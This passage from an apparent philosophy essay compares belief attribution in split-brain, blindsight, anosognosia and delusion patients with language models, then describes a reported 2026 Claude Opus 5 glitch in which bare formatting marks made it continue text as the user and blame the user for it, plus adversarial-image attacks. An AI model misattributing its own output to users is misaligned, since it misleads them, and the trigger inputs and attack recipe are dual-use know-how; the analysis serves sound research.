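The patient's story about the chicken shed is a false belief about his own reasons, and false beliefs are not leaks. The leak is his left hand's choice of a shovel, because nothing he says he believes would lead us to expect it. We can easily predict the choice, though, if we say that his right hemisphere saw snow and connected it with shovels. Researchers routinely write this way. Intentional description still works here if we apply it to half a brain, but it is hard to say what the whole man believes. If we ask him aloud whether he saw snow, he says no, though his left hand's choice seems to show that he did.

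### How many minds?

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, asked how many minds a split-brain patient has. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, sets out the options Nagel considered, with an objection to each.

- **One mind, in the left hemisphere.** But if that hemisphere stopped working, we would not say that the patient no longer had a mind.
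- **Two minds.** But the hemispheres work together very well in everyday life.
- **One mind, poorly integrated.** But it is hard to imagine what it would be like to attend to two tasks at once with no connection between them.
- **One mind that splits in two during experiments.** But the experiments don't change anything in the patient's brain.

Nagel concluded that none of these works and that the question has no answer. If so, "Does he believe it was snowing?" may have no answer either, since we don't know how many believers there are. Bayne disagrees. On his "switch model", the patient always has a single unified consciousness, which moves between the hemispheres. The patient would then have been aware of the snow and the bird's foot at different times.

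More recent experiments have made even the basic facts less certain. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients. As expected, neither could compare shapes on their left with shapes on their right. But both could detect things anywhere in the visual field. They could also recognise an object's location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. Oxford University Press (2017) summarised the conclusion as "conscious unity, but split perception". On this view, one agent sees everything and controls the whole body, but can't combine the two halves of the scene.

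Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that the hemispheres may have been exchanging cues, which they call cross-cueing. In an earlier example, a patient known as LB could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere, but he took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one "stood out". Volz and colleagues add that either hemisphere can guide either arm in simple pointing, and that information about location may cross through deeper parts of the brain.

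Gazzaniga himself once nearly mistook this sort of thing for unity. He flashed "bow" to one of a patient's hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. But when he flashed "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky and a scraper instead of a tall building. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word, and the two ideas were combined only on the paper.

In a later review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), Pinto, Volz and ten other researchers agree that the evidence can't settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to show the choice by imagining something, which a brain scan could detect in each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres regularly made unrelated choices, it would be hard to maintain that the patient had only one mind. Pinto, Villa and colleagues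 (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, still argue that only automatic processes are split.

The newest evidence supports the older view. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, 2025) tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test, they touched a finger that the patient couldn't see, and the patient had to show which finger it was with either the same hand or the opposite one.

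| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct with same hand | Correct with opposite hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Guessing would give 20% or 25%, depending on the version of the test. Some of the samples are tiny because the researchers stopped when patients were struggling, but TJ's results are hard to dismiss. When the researchers put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing. They had already shown that she could feel touches on that hand perfectly well when she answered with that hand.

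TJ also gave an explanation much like the one about the chicken shed. Using her right hand, she couldn't arrange coloured cubes to match a pattern, and she said something was wrong with her eyesight. She then switched to her left hand and quickly made most of the patterns.

### Seeing without knowing it

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Patients say they can't see anything in the affected part of the visual field, but they can make surprisingly good guesses about what is there. *Evaluative experiences* quotes the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz's definition of blindsight as "visual capacity in the absence of acknowledged awareness".

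Weiskrantz's best-known patient was DB. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how experimenters flashed a light in DB's blind area and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched its position only weakly, but when he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one, scoring well above the 50% expected from guessing and doing better as the figures got bigger.

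Some patients use this ability without anyone asking them to guess. *Unconscious knowledge* mentions people with blindsight who shape their hands correctly to grasp an object or walk around obstacles in a room.

When someone walks round a chair that she says she can't see, it's unclear whether she believes the chair is there. That belief would easily explain her detour. But she would deny having it, and she can't use the information to plan anything or tell anyone where the chair is. Perhaps her brain steers her round the chair without her having any belief about it, much as it keeps her upright.

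The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight is a degraded form of conscious vision. *The nature of blindsight* dates this idea to soon after the first studies. On this account, the patient has a faint visual experience but is very cautious about calling it "seeing". Suppose that a flash raises the signal in a patient's brain by an average of 1.5 standard deviations above the background noise. If she has to say which of two moments contained the flash, she can pick the one with the stronger signal and be right 86% of the time. But if she says "I saw it" only when the signal is at least 3.5 standard deviations above the average noise, she will report just 2% of the flashes. So a patient can guess well and still report seeing almost nothing, without having any unconscious vision.

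Some results support this. According to *The nature of blindsight*, certain patients do better when asked whether they are "aware" of a signal than when asked whether they "see" it. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, but a third experiment suggested that GR had severely degraded conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found that whether another patient, SL, seemed to have blindsight or degraded conscious vision depended on how they measured her awareness.

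Other results are hard to explain by caution. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* reports that, with certain stimuli, performance is better on the blind side than on the normal side. It also describes an exclusion task, in which the right answer is the place where the stimulus did *not* appear. A clearer stimulus makes this task easier with normal vision, but in blindsight performance got worse as contrast increased. The stimulus seems to have drawn answers towards its location despite the instruction to avoid it. This is clearly a leak, and it resembles the errors people make in the Stroop task.

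So the same guess of "X" can support different conclusions about what a patient believes. If she has faint conscious vision, we can say that she suspects it was an X but doesn't trust her impression. If her vision is unconscious, it seems better to say that her brain has information about the X but she has no belief about it. We can't tell which is right from her score alone.

### The arm that won't move

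Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own illness or disability. The best-known form concerns hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes patients who say they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. When they try and fail, they often deny that anything is wrong or claim to have moved. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports that this form affects 10–18% of patients in the acute stage of a stroke that weakens one side of the body. Those affected usually have damage in the right hemisphere, so the weakness is on the left.

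The intuitive explanation is an intentional one, that patients refuse to accept their paralysis because the news is unbearable. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn defended a version of this idea. They interviewed relatives and found that patients who denied their paralysis had been more inclined than others to cope by denial before they fell ill. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* discusses this idea alongside its rivals. Patients may also lack the sensations that would let them notice the arm is weak, or may feel the arm moving. Another proposal is that the brain no longer compares the movement a person intended with the one she made.

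Motivated denial probably doesn't fully explain why some patients deny their paralysis. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, point out that these disorders can affect one domain of awareness and spare others, and that stimulating the balance organs, for instance by putting water in the ear, can change them. It isn't clear why stimulation would have this effect if patients were only avoiding bad news.

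Some patients who deny their paralysis still act as if they knew about it. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that some avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. Others approach physical tasks in a way that makes sense only for a person with one working arm. For example, someone with one good arm has to support a tray in the middle, rather than hold it by the sides as people with two good arms do.

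Reaction times provide further evidence. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes an experiment in which Nardone and colleagues asked patients to respond to a target while distracting words appeared. Words connected with paralysis slowed the patients down compared with healthy people, but neutral words didn't. This is weaker evidence than avoiding a task, because a patient who often hears doctors talk about paralysis might find the word distracting without believing it applies to her.

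Suppose a woman says sincerely that her left arm is fine, then asks her neighbour to open a jar that she would once have opened herself. Her request suggests that she believes the arm isn't fine, despite what she says. Dennett's usual repair doesn't help, because the belief that explains her words doesn't explain her request. We could say that she believes both things, or that she knows about the arm "deep down", but this mostly restates the problem.

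### Are delusions beliefs?

Philosophers have had much the same argument about delusions. In Capgras syndrome, for example, a man insists that an impostor has replaced his wife. Some men with this delusion attack the supposed impostor, but others are friendly to her and don't look for their missing wives.

Gregory Currie suggested that people with delusions mistake their imaginings for beliefs. *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (Bayne and Pacherie, 2005) argues against Currie that delusions are beliefs, and *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bortolotti, 2011) agrees. A person who thinks that spies live next door may move house several times or cut off her family to protect them, and nobody would do that because of something she was only imagining.

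Bortolotti's main argument resembles the one that defends calling language models believers by pointing to human error. Delusions resist evidence, fit badly with a person's other beliefs and sometimes have no effect on behaviour. But ordinary beliefs have all these faults too, if usually to a lesser degree. People dismiss evidence against their own theories and accept similar evidence against a rival's. If irrationality disqualified delusions from being beliefs, it would also disqualify many states that we regard as typical beliefs. Bortolotti's test is whether the person endorses the idea, by asserting it with conviction, giving reasons for it and acting on it when the circumstances are right.

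The remaining case is the patient who says that the nurses are poisoning her and then eats the food they bring. Bortolotti replies that people with delusions often have other problems, such as depression or a lack of motivation, which can stop them from acting on a belief. That may be right about some patients, but eating the food takes more effort than leaving it, so a lack of motivation doesn't easily explain why this patient eats.

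In *Mad Belief?*, Schwitzgebel (2011) prefers to say that such a patient neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe that the food is poisoned. He invents a woman, Daiyu, to show why a belief needs the right effects. Daiyu supposedly believes that most pearls are white, but she says that most are black, would never suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery, and isn't surprised by a purple one. Her supposed belief only makes her flush on one side when she talks on the phone and say "seventeen" when someone asks for a number. Schwitzgebel thinks she obviously doesn't believe that most pearls are white. We can imagine a series of people between Daiyu and an ordinary believer, each only slightly different from the next, with no sharp line between those who believe it and those who don't.

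"Tall" works the same way. If someone asks whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, the best answer may be his height. Similarly, we can say that the patient accuses the nurses and eats the food, without insisting on a yes or no about belief. This also seems the best way to describe the woman with the paralysed arm. We lose nothing by describing her this way, because the fuller description tells us what to expect both when we ask about the arm and when we hand her a jar.

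Bortolotti objects that courts and doctors often need a yes or no answer about whether a person believes something, since this may affect whether she is responsible for what she did or can make her own decisions. Schwitzgebel anticipated this objection and answered that these judgments should be complicated when the case is. Porcher proposes that scientists should explain delusions by the processes that produce them, and that we should keep the word "belief" for settings such as therapy and the courts, where we can't avoid it.

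These writers mostly agree about what the patients say and do, but they disagree about which of these things make something a belief. So Noordhof, in *Doxasticism and Delusion*, makes the defence of delusions as beliefs depend on getting the nature of belief right. People who give most weight to sincere speech will say that the woman believes her arm works, while people who give more weight to her actions will say that she knows it doesn't. We face the same choice with a blindsight patient who walks round a chair. With a split-brain patient, we also have to decide whose speech and whose actions to count.

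### What families and clinicians do

People who live or work with these patients have to interpret them without waiting for philosophers to agree. A daughter whose mother denies her paralysis doesn't trust her mother's claim that she can manage the stairs, but she attributes it to the stroke and doesn't accuse her of lying. She still asks what her mother wants for lunch, believes her when she says the soup is cold, and expects her to be cross if visitors come late. She has stopped relying on intentional description only when the subject is the paralysis.

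Bekir and colleagues' experiments show how carefully clinicians can limit what they conclude from a patient's errors. When TJ closed her eyes and was told to make gestures such as a thumbs-up, her left hand made only 4 of 12 correctly. She might have been tired, unwilling or unable to move the hand properly, so the researchers asked her to copy the same gestures by sight, and the hand got all nine right. This ruled out those explanations, and they concluded that her right hemisphere might have trouble understanding speech. In everything else they treated her as an agent. They relied on her to follow instructions, and when she said that she felt nothing in her left hand, they stopped that test to avoid frustrating her.

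Families seem to treat split-brain patients in the same way. De Haan and colleagues note that the patients and those close to them have the impression that there is one person, whatever happens in the laboratory. Some patients have an "alien hand", which may reach for clothes they don't want to wear. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, they regard the hand as misbehaving and don't report another personality inside them.

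Patients can even do this for themselves. Bortolotti quotes a person with paranoid delusions who decided to "use my unaffected mind to think myself well again". The person treated each paranoid belief as a possible delusion, looked for arguments against it and then replaced it.

When the mother makes her claim about the stairs, her daughter stops believing what she says about her arm and leg, looks for a physical cause and moves the bed downstairs. Nobody dismisses the claim on the grounds that everyone makes mistakes, as defenders of language models sometimes want to do with a model's errors. If we followed this precedent with a model, we would stop describing it by its beliefs in the area where that fails, explain its behaviour there by its construction or training, and keep the description elsewhere if it still works.

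Some delusions stay confined to one topic, but others can spread. Bortolotti notes that a man who begins by thinking that his wife is an impostor may come to believe the same of his whole village. His family then have to give up more and more of their ordinary expectations of him. In the extreme case, Dennett's asylum attendant manages a patient by known patterns of response alone.

### Three things that a model lacks

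Brain-damaged patients usually have an injury that researchers can find without looking at the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A scan, for example, shows whether a surgeon has cut the corpus callosum. BT's normal performance surprised researchers until they checked his scan and the surgeon's report and found that the surgeon had left part of the corpus callosum intact. Language models usually have no comparable injury. When a model fails on an altered riddle, every part is working as its training left it. In the cases so far, the closest thing to a scan is examining the tokenizer, which explains some of the errors in letter counting.

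However, an injury does not always predict how a patient will perform. Bekir and colleagues expected BT to succeed only on visual tests, but he passed every test. NR, whose corpus callosum was completely cut, arranged the cubes equally well with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

We also know roughly where a patient's deficit begins and ends, and it tends to stay the same. When BT repeated the tests more than a year after his first assessment, the results were the same. Deficits can change, as when a patient called J.W. began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery, but people have time to adjust. A developer can replace a model overnight, and the new one may fail in different places. Even models available at the same time differ greatly, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the altered riddles. A model's failures are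 easier to map in one respect, because models don't get tired or upset. A researcher can ask a model the same question ten thousand times, whereas TJ attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

Finally, the woman who denies her paralysis had decades of ordinary life before her stroke. Her family knew what she believed and wanted, and had good reason to think that most of those beliefs and desires survived. So we start out nearly certain that she has beliefs, and one bizarre claim barely changes that. A chat model that disowns its output has no such earlier life for us to compare it with.

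Some people are born without a corpus callosum, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs, so a person doesn't strictly need to have had one earlier in life to count as a believer. We rely on their general behavior and their similarity to other people. We can't appeal to that similarity for a language model, so the case for describing it by its beliefs has to rest on how well the description works outside the area where the model fails.

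## A chat assistant that stopped speaking as itself

A woman who denies that her arm is paralysed is wrong about the arm, but she still speaks as herself and answers the person who asked. In late July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes did neither when a message seemed to break off. It continued the message instead of replying, writing as the user, the author of a letter, or several people in conversation.

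### What users saw

According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic released the model on 24 July. Luke Nicholls, in *What Claude saw below*, gives the fullest account of the glitch. Nicholls is a doctoral student in social psychology who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, and who collected several hundred of the odd responses. The later version of *What Claude Saw Below* dates the first posts on X to 27 July, a technical analysis to 28 July and the post that reached a larger audience to 29 July. (The original version had put the first report on 28 July.)

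On Nicholls's first attempt, Claude replied that nothing had arrived. Nicholls sent the same message again and got a short, accurate biography of their late father, who co-created an encyclopedia of science fiction. On later attempts, Claude produced a dialogue between a "Human" and an "Assistant", a letter from *The Lancet Psychiatry* rejecting a study that Nicholls had never run, and a request to rewrite a story about a duck.

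Nicholls had switched on Claude's memory, which adds notes about the user to each conversation, and many of the names and projects came from those notes. When Claude wrote as Luke, the background facts were mostly right but the grammar and phrasing were wrong. Nicholls suspects this was because the notes only summarise past conversations.

When Nicholls asked a follow-up question, Claude insisted that Nicholls had written the strange text. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same reaction. This resembles the split-brain patient's story about the chicken shed, but Claude's mistake was more understandable, because text in a user's voice normally comes from the user.

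### Which messages set it off

*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin’s Nerdy Things, 2026), the technical analysis on a hobbyist's blog, describes 649 requests through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 directly to Anthropic. The blogger had Opus 5 run the tests on itself and GPT-5.6 check the statistics. Messages containing only a formatting mark, of the kind that introduces or separates blocks of text, often produced whole essays, short stories or fake interviews. Replies to one such mark averaged 1,326 tokens. When the mark was missing one character and no longer counted as formatting, the average fell to 96 tokens, and the model correctly remarked that the message looked empty.

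A message that stopped mid-word was not enough to cause the glitch. Opus 5 pointed out the break all 12 times when an ordinary sentence stopped mid-word, but when a document's title did, the model finished the title and went on with the document. In another test, the message was the start of a file header ending in "post", and some replies began by extending that word into a longer label, such as "post_id". The model was therefore continuing the exact characters the user had typed, so the blogger rejected the idea that the text came from a hidden template in the chat software.

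The most likely explanation is that the network took the message for an unfinished document. The table shows how often the same mark produced a document when the blogger sent it directly to Anthropic with different instructions.

| Set-up | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 7–10 of 12 |
| No instructions, with thinking before the reply | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant", without thinking | 9 of 12 |
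| "You are a helpful assistant", with thinking | 1 of 12 |
| One line saying that a user is chatting with Claude | 0 of 24 |

Nicholls produced the glitch hundreds of times in Anthropic's own chat app with a differently worded message. The blogger was therefore too optimistic in concluding that ordinary chatbots are safe because their developers give them instructions like the one in the last row.

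Much of the rest is conjecture. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger the glitch reliably in Opus 5, though it was still easier to trigger in the previous model, Opus 4.8. Some LessWrong readers also found that it no longer worked in the app. A patch would explain this, but Nicholls knew of no public comment from Anthropic. Results also varied between users. One got the glitch about 70% of the time, and another never did in more than 30 tries in the app. A third compared several accounts and suspected that Anthropic routes some of them differently.

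Some users feared they were reading other people's private messages. Nicholls thinks this very unlikely, because the supposed users favoured the same words as Claude, such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing", and mentioned details from Nicholls's own life.

### The character and its author

Five months earlier, three Anthropic researchers had published a theory that fits the glitch well. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a network learns to simulate many characters in the first stage of training, when it learns to continue all sorts of documents. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Further training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose lines are the replies that users read. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs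 and aims to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel.

On this theory, the network is the author, and it may be at fault when the Assistant makes an inhuman mistake. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues consider three explanations:

1. The author wanted the character to be wrong.
2. The author wanted the character to be right but couldn't manage it, perhaps because the author also thought that water boils at 50°C.
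3. The sentence has some other purpose, such as hiding a code in the numbers.

Only the third would count against their theory, because that is the only case where the author has stopped trying to write what the character would say. They attribute the miscounted r's in "strawberry" to the second, because the network itself probably doesn't know how many there are.

They also describe cases in which the network stops writing as the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only a placeholder, of the kind programmers later replace with a real question, it replied with many lines of Python code. Apparently it treated the placeholder as part of a program. This is much like the July glitch, so the theory already allowed for such a glitch, although nobody could have used it to predict which punctuation marks would cause one.

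*R²A* (2026) separates losing the character from playing it badly. In simplified form:

P(reply) = sum over all characters of P(character) × P(reply, given that character)

All these probabilities depend on the conversation so far. The first factor is persona selection and the second is persona realization. The glitch looks like a failure of selection, and the line about a user chatting with Claude prevented it by making the Assistant far more probable. The strawberry error is a failure of realization, because the network selects the right persona but its input doesn't show the individual letters.

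### "3 + 5 = 8"

Ignorance can't explain every contradiction. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning before the reply, the model concluded that this was correct. It then began its reply by calling the equation incorrect, before saying it was correct, apologising for the confusion and affirming the equation again.

Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to combine two incompatible ideas about the Assistant. One is that the Assistant answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they tend to be trick questions. The other is that it is knowledgeable and helpful. They compare the network to an actor given inconsistent stage directions, who may fail to create a believable character despite trying.

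The first idea might have made "No" the most likely opening. The network then had to continue a reply that began with "No", which may be why it called the equation incorrect. But a knowledgeable assistant who had just written "3 + 5 = 8" would notice the mistake, correct it and apologise. The character might take each of these steps at that point in the reply, although nobody would plan the whole reply.

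A weakness of this explanation is that the main evidence for the first stage direction is the model's habit of saying "No". Saying that the network *thinks the Assistant says "No"* only redescribes that habit unless it predicts something further. One test is to ask Haiku to write a scene in which a pupil asks a maths teacher whether 3 + 5 = 8. If the teacher just says yes, the "No" probably belongs to the Assistant's part. If the teacher also says no and then apologises, the network has a verbal habit that affects all its characters, which we can explain without mentioning the Assistant.

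Austin's Nerdy Things recorded a failure in Opus 5 that inconsistent directions would not explain. Within about 1,500 characters, the model had drafted and approved a suitable two-sentence reply to an empty message. It then wrote "Done" 27 times and "Final" 23 times, along with many similar words, before it remarked that it was stuck in a loop and gave the reply. The Assistant's aim is clear throughout, but it doesn't explain the 4,000 characters between the draft and the reply.

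### Can the character description be wrong?

Cappelen and Dever's appeal to abnormal conditions could be used to excuse any failure. The persona selection model could be used the same way if we attribute every sensible reply to the Assistant and every silly one to the network.

The formula allows two explanations when a model gives a wrong answer 30% of the time. The network may be selecting another character in those cases, or it may always select the Assistant and play it badly 30% of the time. We can't tell which from the wrong answers alone. *R²A* also points out that selection and realization needn't be separate parts of the model, so we can't simply inspect one of them.

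The theory could more easily be proved wrong when it predicts the effects of training. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to become more like the sort of person who would have written the training examples. They cite models that learned to put security holes in code and then expressed a desire to harm people. But careless, well-meaning programmers also write plenty of insecure code, so the theory could have explained the opposite result too.

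*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which researchers trained a model on stories with two types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one type mentioned bees and the other mentioned crows, so the researchers could tell which type the Assistant had learned from. The characters most like the Assistant influenced it most. When instructions made the Assistant sarcastic, sarcastic characters had more influence. This effect of resemblance would be hard to explain if "the Assistant" were just a label for good replies.

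But we need some way to tell the character's contribution from the author's when we judge a single reply. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ANIMASK* with characters in story worlds built from books and scripts. They interviewed the characters within the story to check that the model was still playing them, then compared each character's choices with what the model did without the character description. For about three in four choices, the character would accept the model's default. In the rest, the model tended to hold back where the character would have pressed on.

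This suggests that the author has a temperament as well as limits, and that we may mistake the author's caution for the character's. But a chat model with no character description presumably reverts to the Assistant, so the "author" in this experiment may be another character.

Marks and colleagues report a stranger overlap. They wrote a user's message about flipping a coin, where heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and tails meant one that it strongly dislikes. They stopped the message just before the result and had the network continue it as the user. The network wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the network before Assistant training typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

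The user had no reason to share the Assistant's preferences, and how a coin lands doesn't depend on them. Here the character has affected what the author writes for someone else, and this may also have happened in the glitch, when the invented users wrote like Claude. The more the author and the character overlap, the harder it is to attribute a failure to the author without also learning something about the character.

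### Blaming the hand and not the man

People often blame a faulty part and excuse the person. If a man with a tremor spills his tea, we blame the tremor. This is fair because a doctor can observe the tremor when the man isn't holding a cup, and because the man apologises and fetches a cloth. If he shook only when he disliked his guest, we would reconsider whether to excuse him.

Blaming the tokenizer for miscounted letters passes the first of these checks. The reply about 3 + 5 passes the second, because the model corrected itself. The glitch does worse, because nobody outside Anthropic has identified a faulty part, and Claude disowned the strange text only by wrongly attributing it to the user.

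Unlike a man's hand, which is only one part of him, the network writes everything the Assistant says. The Assistant is more like Dr Watson, whom Arthur Conan Doyle gave a war wound in the shoulder in one book and in the leg in the next. Readers blame Conan Doyle and don't suppose that Watson was confused about his own body, but they also accept that there is no fact about where the bullet hit him. If the Assistant is a character in the same sense, there may be no fact about what it believed halfway through its reply about 3 + 5. That would answer the charge that the Assistant has absurd beliefs, but it may then have beliefs only in the sense that Watson does, which is much less than Cappelen and Dever claim for ChatGPT.

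The best intentional explanation of the glitch is that the network took the message for an unfinished document. This explains why the model treated a broken title differently from a broken sentence, and why one line about a chat prevented the mistake. The explanation has to be about the network, because an Assistant that misread a message would still reply as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the network. If we share their caution, we have to explain the glitch by the network's training on documents and treat it as a case where our description of the Assistant fails.

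### A loss without an injury

As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, nothing in Opus 5 had broken. The glitch appeared through both Amazon's service and Anthropic's, so a faulty server is an unlikely cause. A punctuation mark was enough to make the model stop speaking as the Assistant, and the Assistant returned in the next ordinary chat. By contrast, a change of context can't restore the connection in a patient whose corpus callosum has been cut.

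The two kinds of failure also call for different precautions. The daughter of the woman who denies her paralysis needs to doubt her mother only on that subject. During the glitch, a user can't rely on any sentence to express the Assistant's views, even one that begins with "I". Nicholls got a claim to be conscious in one response and a denial of any inner life in another. But once the user starts a normal chat, the glitch is no reason to distrust Claude on any particular subject.

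### Dreaming and talking in one's sleep

Nicholls compares the responses to dreams because they rearranged familiar material. A researcher who studies delusions, for example, became a character who had them. In the blogger's tests, where the model had no notes about a user, the responses kept returning to map-makers. Nicholls adds that a nightmare can contain things the dreamer would never want, and sees no stable hidden Claude behind the disturbing responses.

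Dreaming is a better precedent than brain damage, because healthy people dream every night and wake up as themselves. If a man says in his sleep that the train leaves from the kitchen, his wife doesn't conclude that he believes it, or that he has no beliefs about trains. If she wants to know what he believes, she asks him in the morning.

But she can tell he is asleep without relying on what he says, because his eyes are closed and he doesn't answer her. So far, users have had to recognise the glitch from the text alone.

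Researchers may be able to find a better sign inside the network. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a network's internal activity that seems to encode its identity as an AI assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activity away from the Assistant's end, models seemed to lose their identity as assistants. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also describes the Assistant as distinct in a model's internal representations. Anthropic could measure where a model is on this axis during the glitch and during the reply about 3 + 5. If the persona selection model is right, the model should be far from the Assistant's end during the glitch and close to it during the reply. If the two measurements were the same, we would have less reason to say that the network loses the character during the glitch and plays it badly in the reply.

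The comparison with sleep also doesn't fit the model's state before it starts to write. A person is usually either asleep or awake before speaking. When the blogger sent Opus 5 the same mark ten times, the replies ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. A network given the same input does practically the same computation before its first token, so the model can't have been "awake" before the short replies and "asleep" before the long ones. It gave some probability to each kind of reply, and random sampling determined which kind it wrote.

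The first word of a reply also doesn't settle who will speak for the rest of it. Nicholls saw responses in which the speaker changed near the end and the new speaker disowned what had just been said. In one of the blogger's tests, Opus 5 invented a message from a user who was learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother, and broke it off mid-sentence. The model then took this for a real message that someone had failed to finish, guessed at the missing question and gave good advice about the dough. A person who woke from a dream might remember someone in it, but wouldn't go on helping them as if they were real.

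## Inputs built to cause errors

Anyone who knew which punctuation mark triggered the July glitch could make Opus 5 stop speaking as the Assistant. Researchers also search for such weak points deliberately. An input found or built to make a system err is called an adversarial input. If a model has many of them, descriptions of its beliefs and aims may work in ordinary use but fail whenever an attacker chooses.

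Altered pictures are the best-known example. People see a panda in one altered photograph, but an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Few people would say that a classifier believes anything, because it only picks labels. But similar networks process the pictures that users show to vision-language models, and psychologists have tested altered pictures on people too.

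### Turning a panda into a gibbon

While training a classifier, engineers use a number called the loss to measure how wrong its answers are. They compute the gradient of the loss, or how much the loss would change if each of the network's internal settings went up slightly, and then nudge every setting in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can leave the network unchanged and compute instead how the loss would change if each pixel in the picture got slightly brighter, then nudge every pixel in the direction that *raises* the loss.

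The simplest recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the picture)

The sign is +1 where brightening a pixel raises the loss and −1 where brightening lowers it. The attacker chooses ε, the limit on how far any pixel value may move. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

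To see how such small changes can matter, imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. Suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the total for a certain photograph is 5. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 0.007 and raises each value that has a negative weight by 0.007. Each of these changes lowers the total by only 0.00007, but together they lower it by

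150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01 = 10.5

The total is now −5.5, and the classifier no longer outputs "panda". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03. So a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and still mislabel one that looks clean.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits. With a much larger ε of 0.25, which left the digits legible to people, the network misread 89.4% of them, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A similar network whose training included altered digits misread 17.9% of such digits. Training on digits with random noise hardly helped.

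They thought that real networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the simple classifier that only multiplies and adds. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the networks departed from simple adding more in the attacker's direction than in random ones, which is the opposite of what that explanation predicts. So the arithmetic above shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why real networks fail.

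### Showing the pictures to people

An altered picture made to fool one network often fools others, and a picture that already fools several is more likely to fool another. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They took ten networks and added a layer in front of each that blurs the edges of the picture, as the human eye does. They then made pictures that fooled all ten networks at once and showed them to 38 volunteers.

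The volunteers saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and pressed a button for one of two answers, such as "cat" or "dog". The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255. People could notice the changes, but with time to look, they could still tell what the picture showed.

To test whether the alterations caused mistakes simply by making pictures messier, Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures with the same pattern turned upside down, which is just as messy but has almost no effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, both answers on offer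 were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane with a pattern that made networks answer "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They reliably favoured the answer the pattern was made for when they responded quickly, but not when they took longer.

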